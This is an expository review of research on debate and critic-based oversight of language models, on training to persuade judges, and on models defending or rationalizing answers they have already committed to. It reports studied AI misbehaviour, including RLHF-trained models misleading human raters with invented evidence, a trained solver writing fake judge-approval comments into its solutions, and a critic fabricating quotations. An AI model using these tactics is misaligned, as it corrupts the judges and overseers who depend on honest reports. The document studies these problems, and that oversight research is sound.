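In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported an experiment in which models chose their own positions on questions with known answers. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A proposer gave a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it before either of them argued. Both kept their positions for two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, they also ran open consultancies, in which the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

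The table shows how the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the score that gives equal weight to "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
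| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. With simpler instructions, the judge did better without a critic, so the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. On the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions the judge endorsed fell by 7.3 to 10 points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. When the judge saw only the solution and this opening, with no rebuttals, 94% to 99% of its verdicts on the pairs that benefited were the same as after a full debate.

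A good opening gives the judge something to check. A critic of the payments program, for example, could disagree and tell the reviewer to try two payments with the same timestamp. If the reviewer runs that test and both payments appear on one invoice, another round of arguments will add little.

The judge learns more from the critic's decision to disagree when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This was true of the three pairs that benefited, where the comparison is with the judge working without a critic or any speeches. Judges who heard from the critic had a macro-F1 within three points of the critic's own. On the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, so the judge had little to learn from it.

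The judges in those two pairs also became less careful when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues read a sample of transcripts to see whether judges had worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. In consultancies, gpt-oss-20B had done so 67% to 82% of the time, depending on whether the proposer made speeches. With a critic, it did so 16% to 31% of the time, and tended to summarise what each side had said instead.

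More computation doesn't explain debate's gains, at least on the programming problems. When Elasky and colleagues used two independent consultants instead of one, the judge still did worse than with debate. The second consultant added more advocacy but no check on the solution.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule about when critics help. The experiment also doesn't test deliberate deception, because both models argue for positions they chose and nobody told them to deceive the judge. A judge whose verdicts follow the critic's opinion does well if the critic is honest and capable, but a dishonest critic could help a faulty program pass by agreeing with the proposer.

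The experiment also can't show whether fixed positions were a good idea, because nobody was allowed to withdraw one. If the critic's opening exposes the timestamp bug, the proposer must still spend its next speech defending the program. This doesn't seem to have misled the judges much, since they reached nearly the same verdicts without the later speeches. But a proposer allowed to withdraw its answer might have corrected the bug, and a verdict on the original program can't measure that.

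The rule may do more harm when the critic made the mistake. Critics mostly erred by failing to object to a wrong solution. A critic that first agrees that the payments program is correct, then notices the bug while writing its speech, can't switch sides to warn the reviewer.

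## What training to convince a judge does to the answers

The verdicts in those experiments did not change the models that had argued. When a developer uses verdicts as a training reward, each batch updates the model and can change both the answer it commits to and how it defends it.

*Open consultancy* did not settle whether a consultant that picks its own side and is trained to be as convincing as possible will come to defend answers it thinks are wrong because they are easier to argue for. Roger expected honest arguments to be more convincing on most questions, at least for models of the size then in use. He gave a 70% chance that, after reinforcement learning, open consultancy would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on the reading questions that Khan and colleagues used.

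### The same wrong answers, better defended

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came close to running this experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked a small language model questions about long passages and offered it a right answer and a tempting wrong one for each question. The model picked an answer and argued for it, and a second model that imitated human raters supplied the reward. In one version the raters had judged arguments of this kind, and in another they had compared chatbots on a public website. The researchers also rewarded a separate model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because they had noticed that human reviewers mostly rely on a few simple tests.

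People then reviewed the models' work on 250 questions or problems from each task. They had three minutes for each reading question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
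| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had just one wrong answer, so reviewers saw the same false answer both times. The increase must therefore come from how the model argued for it.

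Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often easy to recognize. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, such arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable, which makes it harder for a judge to catch false answers by looking for contradictions. The model's programs also became harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

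The model could choose its answer but had no later turn to withdraw it, and the design didn't deliberately reward admitting a mistake. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the imperfect reward was probably the cause, and it seems to have changed the defence much more than the choice of answer. The study doesn't show what the model believed, though, since a small model that defends a wrong answer may have misread the passage.

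### Trained debaters and trained consultants

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the other early training study, assigned each debater an answer instead of letting it choose. It used reading questions from the same collection, but the judge couldn't see the story. At each turn, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote two speeches for its assigned side. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each speech and trained the model towards the one that left the judge more confident in that side. Since both speeches defended the same answer, the model could learn to argue better but not to choose a better answer, and conceding would have lowered its reward.

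During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. The judge sided with consultants 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but its accuracy didn't improve.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also tried the speeches on a different judge, GPT-4o. The debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

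Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from the judge reading a case for each answer, and rebuttal added little. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% when reading two consultants side by side who hadn't seen each other's speeches, and 77% with debate.

### A critic in the training loop

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a model that chose its answer and faced an opponent. The problems resembled those in a hard American mathematics competition. The same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems. At first the trained model solved slightly fewer problems than the judge, but it soon solved more.

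The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Solution only.** Alice gives a solution and the judge votes eight times. Her reward *r* is the share of votes that call her final answer correct.
- **Solution and critique.** Bob criticises the solution before the vote and earns 1 − *r*. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
- **Solution, critique and rebuttal.** Alice replies to Bob before the vote, and her reply earns the same *r* as her solution.

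They also trained a model directly on the true answers, as an approximate ceiling. The other runs used the true answers only to measure results.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob's critique, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, which closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% ceiling. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

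Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's errors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose Alice solves 75 of 100 problems. Early in training, the judge accepts 70 of her right answers and 5 of her wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.73. Later it accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Her reward has risen from 0.75 to 0.94 with no improvement in her answers, and the coefficient has fallen to 0.34. In the real runs, the coefficient fell steadily without Bob and held up for much longer with him. Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones both lower the coefficient, so a drop doesn't show whether Alice or Bob misled the judge.

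Without Bob, Alice's tricks were crude. She wrote comments into her solution as if the judge or an opponent had already approved it. By 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% she did it almost always. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch, if the secretary always takes the top letter from a pile and has already typed letter 8 of 9. The correct answer is 704, but Alice assumed that letter 9 would always come next and got 128. She added remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge retraced her steps and accepted 128. Over these runs, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

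The improvement may not be entirely due to Bob. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning alone could have delayed some of the tricks.

### Bob stops conceding

Bob's default instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. Instructing him instead to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour. The reward explains why he stopped conceding. Bob earns nothing if he confirms a right answer and all eight votes go to Alice, but he earns 0.125 if he complains that the problem doesn't specify real or complex numbers and one vote changes.

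Alice had no reason to concede either, since the judge ruled only on her original answer. Her instructions for the rebuttal were to argue against Bob's critique as hard as she could, and the judge knew she would do so even if she was wrong.

The rebuttal helped when the judge was weak but made no difference with the ordinary judge. To weaken the judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could rebut him, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and both its verdicts and Alice's accuracy held up better, even though her replies were full of capital letters and accusations. So a one-sided defence can be useful when the attack is dishonest. Alice could not withdraw her answer in any version of the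 experiment, so it can't show whether that would have worked better.

Bob also benefits from speaking second because he can fit a false objection to whatever Alice wrote. In their commentary on the work, Kenton and colleagues accept that he may lie, because after training they use only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a highly motivated defence lawyer. But when they didn't limit the length of his critiques, he fooled the judge so often that Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they could cut off explanations that the judge needed.

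Kenton and colleagues tried a few gentler rules. In preliminary runs, allowing draws worked no better than having no critic. They also froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob. When they rewarded Bob for saying correctly whether Alice was right, he learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which meant supporting Alice whenever she was right, he improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway, and rewarding a critic for honest concessions has little effect if the judge ignores them.

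### Does the model defend what it thinks is false?

One of their tests comes close to Roger's question. They told Alice to solve each problem privately, then hide a mistake in her visible solution and convince the judge of a wrong answer. Her accuracy started far lower than usual, and at first she sometimes gave herself away with lines like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, both with and without Bob, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as an Alice who wasn't told to lie. At that stage, true answers evidently got more reward than false ones, as Roger predicted. An instruction to lie is a mild test, however, because deception might be harder to train out of a model that has its own reasons to deceive.

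The later decline without Bob is less reassuring, but it isn't clear evidence of lying. Alice may stop solving the problems once flattering commentary wins votes for any answer, because the reward no longer depends on getting the mathematics right. Roger worried about a model that knows the right answer and gives another. Researchers could look for this by comparing the answer in Alice's private reasoning with the one she submits.

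In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a related question without training anything. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, scored them with a weaker judge, and measured how accuracy changed as it selected more strongly for high scores. Stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on visual puzzles but lowered it on programming problems, because the judge scored some wrong programs above right ones. Adding a critic removed that harm. The test covered only 28 questions, and the selection used the judge's actual scores, including random errors that a consultant couldn't have predicted. It also didn't show that the model could identify the wrong programs. The results suggest that the most convincing answer is correct on some tasks and wrong on others.

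The two groups got different results on whether the critic needs to learn. Arcadia Alignment got almost the same accuracy whether or not it selected for stronger critiques. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't learn were no better than having no critic. This may be because picking the best of 20 solutions puts far less pressure on a fixed critic than a long training run does.

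### Paying a model to change its mind

A rule that rewards concessions could easily produce a model that gives in to everyone. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) addressed this by training models both on dialogues in which they should resist persuasion and on dialogues in which they should accept a correction. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, built this balance into the reward. Their model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against its own answer, judges whether the challenger's answer is right, and then gives a final answer. The first answer, the judgment and the final answer are checked against an answer key, while the challenge earns no reward.

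The table shows the rewards when the ruling is right in every case where the final answer is right, and wrong otherwise.

| First answer | Challenger's answer | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |

A model that has made a mistake gains 1.9 by accepting a valid correction, and a model that was right loses 1.9 by giving in. Being right at first still scores higher than accepting a correction, so the first answer matters even though the model can withdraw it. The last row could lead a model to start with a deliberate mistake, but first answers didn't become less accurate.

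Abbasloo and Cheng then put 327 questions to the models with challenges from 17 sources, most of them other models.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge, before and after | Reached the right answer after a right challenge, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% → 88.9% | 84.1% → 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 25.1% → 89.5% | 93.2% → 55.4% |

Before training, the models gave in to almost any challenge, so the training mostly taught them to hold firm. They also became much worse at accepting valid corrections, but their accuracy after a challenge still rose on this test, by 12.3 points for Qwen and 15.4 for Gemma. The models also got better at distinguishing valid challenges from invalid ones. One measure of this multiplies the odds that a model keeps a correct answer by the odds that it accepts a valid correction. The result is 1 for a model that is equally likely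 to hold firm whether it is right or wrong. It rose from 6.0 to 9.1 for Qwen and from 4.6 to 10.6 for Gemma.

Training for accuracy alone didn't have this effect. In a separate test, the untrained Qwen abandoned a right answer on 10.3% of all questions. The figure was 13.9% after training on first answers alone and 12.2% after SCoRe, an earlier method for teaching models to correct themselves. The new reward cut it to 1.0%. When the model went through the whole exchange but was rewarded only for its first answer, the figure was 14.0%, so practice at facing objections didn't help unless the later answer was rewarded too.

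All of this depends on the answer key, which developers don't have for the questions debate is meant for. If a fallible judge replaced the answer key, a model could get more reward by abandoning a correct answer the judge doubted than by keeping it.

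## Language models that answer first and reason afterwards

In the training experiments, models learned to defend their answers because they were rewarded for persuading the judge. A language model may also defend a wrong answer without such a reward, because of how it generates text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to what is likely to follow the text so far, including its own words. In the texts it learned from, reasons that follow "yes" usually support it. Once the model has written "yes", it is therefore more likely to write reasons for "yes", whether or not they are true.

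A model that answers first can take its answer back without penalty, so it hasn't precommitted in the strict sense. It could write "yes" and then "actually, no", but in practice it often doesn't.

### A guess and its explanation

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that models can invent false reasons for answers they have already given. The researchers expected errors when a model answers before explaining and the question takes more steps than the model can carry out while producing one token, such as whether a large number is prime. A model that opens with "no" has had almost no chance to look for factors, and its explanation must then supply factors that may not exist. GPT-4, for example, said that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. That product is 9,685, and when the researchers asked separately, GPT-4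 said that 13 isn't a factor of 9,677.

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- **Primes.** Is this number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The answer was always yes.
- **Senators.** Did any US senator both represent this state and attend this college? The answer was always no.
- **Flights.** Do these 12 one-way flights connect one city to another? The answer was always no.

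Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT opened with "yes" or "no" about 98% of the time and GPT-4 about 96%. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17%. The researchers then took the false claims from the models' explanations and asked the same model about each one in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers call this pattern snowballing, because one mistake leads the model into others that it wouldn't otherwise make.

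A lack of time to think can't fully explain scores this low, since a coin toss would get half the questions right. Every question in a set had the same answer, so a model that leaned towards the wrong word would fail on most of the set. The right answer to the follow-up questions was also "no", which would raise the score of a model that tends to say no. But the models' original mistakes on the senator and flight questions were "yes" answers, so a general preference for "no" can't explain the result.

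Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their mistakes. They made none on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But when GPT-4 still went wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. In one case, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the one that didn't exist. So reasoning first prevents the model from committing to an answer too early, but a mistake early in the reasoning can still lead to more false claims.

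### Whether newer models still do it

Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer. These reasoning models largely avoid committing to a hasty answer, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that mistakes already in the text still influence them.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They edited the record of earlier turns to control how many of the model's previous answers were wrong. Without reasoning, models became less accurate at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, even models with over 200 billion parameters. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

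The Qwen3 models may have managed this by ignoring the history. Sinha and colleagues observed that the models' reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers, and deleting the history also helped the models that didn't reason. A model that has to defend its earlier answer to a judge can't ignore that answer.

Reasoning models do worse when they have to work with an earlier attempt. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that a failed attempt in the prompt makes them more likely to make similar errors, even when the attempt is labelled as wrong. The effect was strongest in smaller open models and weaker in frontier models. One of the smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B, got worse as it repeatedly revised its own work. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), large models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly but struggled to recover when researchers inserted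 the same thoughts into their reasoning.

Models also tend to repeat the particular mistake they have seen. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on graduate-level science questions after showing them wrong answers, attributed either to the user or to the model itself. Over 75% of the models' wrong choices matched a mistake they had seen. If a question has four options and the model has seen one mistake, a random wrong choice would match it a third of the time.

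Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct their own errors as often as a user's. He put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. He defined the "blind spot" as the relative drop in that rate when the error was in the model's own reply. A model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

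Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89% of the blind spot on average, so the models could evidently correct these errors but rarely started to do so without a prompt. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The example answers used to train ordinary models typically contain no words like "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens.

But Tsui had planted these errors. When he took mistakes that models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4% to 11%. That is far below the shares from 2023, though the researchers in those tests had asked about the exact false claim. Many real mistakes probably persist because the model lacks the knowledge to recognize them, and letting it withdraw its answer wouldn't help with those.

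Snowballing in long factual answers seems to get relatively worse as models grow. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After a true claim, the smallest model's next claim was false 74% of the time and the largest model's 29%. After a false claim, these rates rose to roughly 80% in the smallest model, a factor of 1.08, and 50% in the largest, a factor of 1.71. The largest model was still more reliable, but a first mistake had more effect on its next claim. Hard topics also produce runs of errors, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed true and false claims. The model's measured uncertainty jumped at the first false claim but halved within a single token.

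### What happens when a model can see its first answer

None of these experiments separates the effect of having answered from the effect of the knowledge that led to the answer. A model may stick with "yes" because it still has good reason to think so. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects with a method that wouldn't work on people, because people remember what they said.

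Researchers asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave it a second prompt that let it change its answer. In half the conditions, the second prompt included the model's first answer. In the other half, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx", which showed that the model had answered but not which latitude it had chosen. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so the conditions differed only in whether the first answer was visible.

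The second prompt also mentioned another model, which either agreed with the first answer, disagreed, or had its answer replaced by "xx" too. The prompt gave this adviser's accuracy as 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%. The researchers made up the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. Two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 conditions. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each one. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

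Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. When the advice contradicted its answer, Gemma switched 85% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39% if it was visible. Showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

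The researchers compared these reactions with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine a prior belief with new evidence. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Gemma's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so it should keep its answer. But when its answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to 37% and it would switch.

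The table shows how far Gemma's average confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Without advice, seeing the answer only did harm. When the adviser disagreed, seeing the answer brought Gemma's confidence closer to the ideal, because its bias toward its own answer offset its overreaction to criticism. The two errors almost cancelled out in the larger Gemma 3 27B, whose average confidence was within one point of the ideal. GPT-4o's confidence was still 25 points too low with its answer visible. Some bias toward its first answer can therefore accidentally help a model that overreacts to criticism.

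When the researchers replaced the model's first answer with an obviously wrong one on an easy task, the model usually corrected it, so it wasn't just copying. When they said that the first answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared, and the model switched 33% of the time with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden. But the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made its answer easier to dismiss. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias towards consistency with the model's own earlier answers, similar to the one people show after making a choice.

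OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed the same pattern on a smaller set of questions, changing its answer 43% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 18% when it was visible. But o1-preview had reasoned privately before giving its first answer. If it could no longer see that reasoning, the answer was a useful record of its conclusion, and keeping it was partly sensible. Gemma had answered immediately, so it could work out again anything its first answer contained.

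### Answers settled before the reasoning starts

A model's answer can also be fixed before it starts writing, even when it writes its reasoning first. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trace research on this to two groups in 2023. Turpin and colleagues found that models justified biased answers with convincing but misleading reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues found that larger models sometimes gave answers that didn't depend on their written reasoning.

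Cox and his co-authors gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, just before the first word of reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and used the difference between the two averages to predict the model's answers to new questions. The table shows the results for one model, Gemma 2 9B. A prediction score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

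| Task | Prediction score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

Reasoning barely changed the model's accuracy on the tasks where the answer was most predictable. Logical deduction was the least predictable task and the one where reasoning helped most, presumably because the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

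Even when a model's answer can be predicted before it reasons, the reasoning can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the models usually gave the same answer, so they hadn't needed the reasoning. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

The researchers also pushed the models' activations towards the opposite answer during reasoning. The models often changed their answers, and some invented facts to support the new answers, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A judge would have to catch both kinds of post-hoc justification. But the researchers pushed at every token, which is a stronger influence than a decision made once at the start. In a reasoning model, the same method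 rarely changed the answer.

In much larger reasoning models, when the model settles on an answer depends on how difficult the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on general-knowledge questions and on harder graduate-level science questions. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer by reading it from the model's activations, by interrupting the model and making it answer, and by asking another model, which saw only the text so far, whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

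On the general-knowledge questions, the first two methods often found the answer long before it was apparent from the text. For 215 of 522 questions, R1's activations pointed to one answer with at least 90% confidence throughout. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the answer in its activations never changed. On the science questions, the activations and the text moved towards an answer at about the same pace, especially in R1. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that activations in the first few tokens of reasoning already indicate whether the answer will be correct.

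Some changes of mind in the text are real. In a question about Python, R1 favoured an answer that was right for Python 2, then noticed the question was about Python 3. Its activations switched to the new answer at about the same time. Reconsiderations and sudden realisations were also about twice as common in responses where R1 wasn't confident throughout as in those where it was. A judge who sees a model hesitate therefore has some reason to believe it was unsure, at least if the model hasn't been trained to fake hesitation.

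### Reasoning towards an answer the model already favours

Training can give a model a preference that it then reasons to justify. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3 8B habits such as recommending a larger reward later over a smaller one now. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify what it had learned to do. A model trained to comply with harmful requests argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness.

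In four of the five settings, the instructions told the model to say what it thought the right answer was before going through the principles, and this instruction could have produced the justifications. When the researchers removed it, slanted reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. They also found that a small model checking the answers sometimes caught a violation when it saw only the answer but approved it after reading the reasoning.

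Howe and Carroll point out that the model may really have reached its decision by weighing the principles in the slanted way it describes. A judge who could confirm this would still have to check whether the reasoning was any good.

Models seem to be especially influenced by an answer they appear to have given already. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, and counted how often the models switched to the hinted option. An expert's suggestion had a considerable effect, and a tag marking one option as correct had the least. The strongest hint was a prewritten answer placed in the model's own turn. Because the user then asked the model to explain that answer, it's hard to say how much of the effect came from the model appearing to have written it. The models resisted the hints most on algebra problems,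 where they could calculate the answer, and least on common-sense questions.

The researchers used activations recorded before any reasoning to predict whether a hint would change the model's answer. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of another model that had read all the reasoning. Traces of the hinted option faded from the model's activations as it reasoned and then returned near the end, even when the written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

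### Whether AI graders should score first or explain first

If an AI grader gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't affect the verdict. Explaining first lets the grader work through the case, but a mistake in the explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

The results don't clearly favour either order. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a model with 32 billion parameters to score short texts, and found that its scores agreed better with people's when it gave the score first. Scoring first also cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10, because the researchers needed only the score. This result comes from one model on a simple task that may have required little reasoning.

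*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistently language models graded when they explained first and when they gave only a verdict. Without explanations, graders generally became less consistent on easy cases. On hard cases, weaker graders often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared the verdict implied by a grader's first token with the verdict after it had written its full response. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. When graders did open with a verdict, they sometimes reasoned their way to the opposite one, but in at most 5.5% of cases. This low reversal rate could mean that the first verdict was usually sound or that graders usually defended it in their explanations,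 and the rate alone can't show which.

Forcing graders to give a verdict first when they otherwise wouldn't had a much larger effect. Three Qwen3 graders didn't open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs of responses they compared. When Villuri and colleagues read a verdict from the first token in these cases, it mostly favoured whichever response came first. After they swapped the two responses, the forced verdict picked the other response on 90% of these pairs, compared with 48% for verdicts given after the grader's full response. Average accuracy can hide this bias, since a grader that always picks the first response is right half the time if the better one comes first half the time.

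### When thinking longer makes the answer worse

An early answer can be nearly as good as a later one. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as its activations showed 95% confidence in an answer. On the general-knowledge questions, R1 kept 97% of its usual performance and used 68% fewer tokens. On the science questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its performance and halved the tokens. Most of what R1 wrote after that point made little difference to its answer, so a judge would have lost little by hearing the answer sooner.

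Longer reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. In the tests by Cox and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model spotted anachronisms 78% of the time without reasoning and 67% with it. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that ordinary models beat reasoning models on the logic test LogiQA2, by 58.4% to 54.1%. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong only when they reasoned, and found that the models had often overanalysed the question or applied a rule where it didn't belong.

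These seem to be exceptions on tasks that need little calculation. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, the reasoning models were more accurate on four of six tests, and on tasks that reward step-by-step work they recovered from mistakes two to three times as often. Checking the payments program is closer to that kind of task. A model can't find a bug in a few thousand lines of code by producing one token, so an immediate "the program is correct" is a guess, and the explanation after it will be an argument for that guess. Roger favoured thinking first for its effect on the model's incentives, but it also gives the model time to trace the payments.

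Thinking privately before answering makes a model more likely to be right on hard questions, but it may not make the model more likely to change its answer later, since o1-preview still kept answers that it had thought about. A developer who wants a fresh opinion could delete the first answer from the record and ask the model to solve the problem again. The developer should probably do this before showing the model any criticism, because Gemma, with its first answer hidden, changed its answer 85% of the time when an adviser disagreed.

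## What taking a position does to people's later reasoning

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's attachment to its first answer with a bias that people show after making a choice. Psychologists have studied that bias since at least the 1950s by asking people to state a view, having them choose before all the evidence is in, or giving them a side to argue. People could still change their minds in most of these experiments, so few involved strict precommitment.

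### Stating a view to other people

Writing down a correct answer can help a person stick to it when others disagree. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) asked 101 students which of three lines was the same length as another. The task was easy, but each student also learned other people's supposed answers, which the experimenters had made unanimously wrong on 24 of the 36 trials.

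Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned anyone else's, but they could still announce a different one afterwards. The table shows the average number of times a student went along with the wrong answer.

| What the student did first | Others hidden behind partitions | Others in the same room |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each trial | 3.9 | Not tested |
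| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and threw it away at the end | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet and handed it in | 1.4 | 2.5 |

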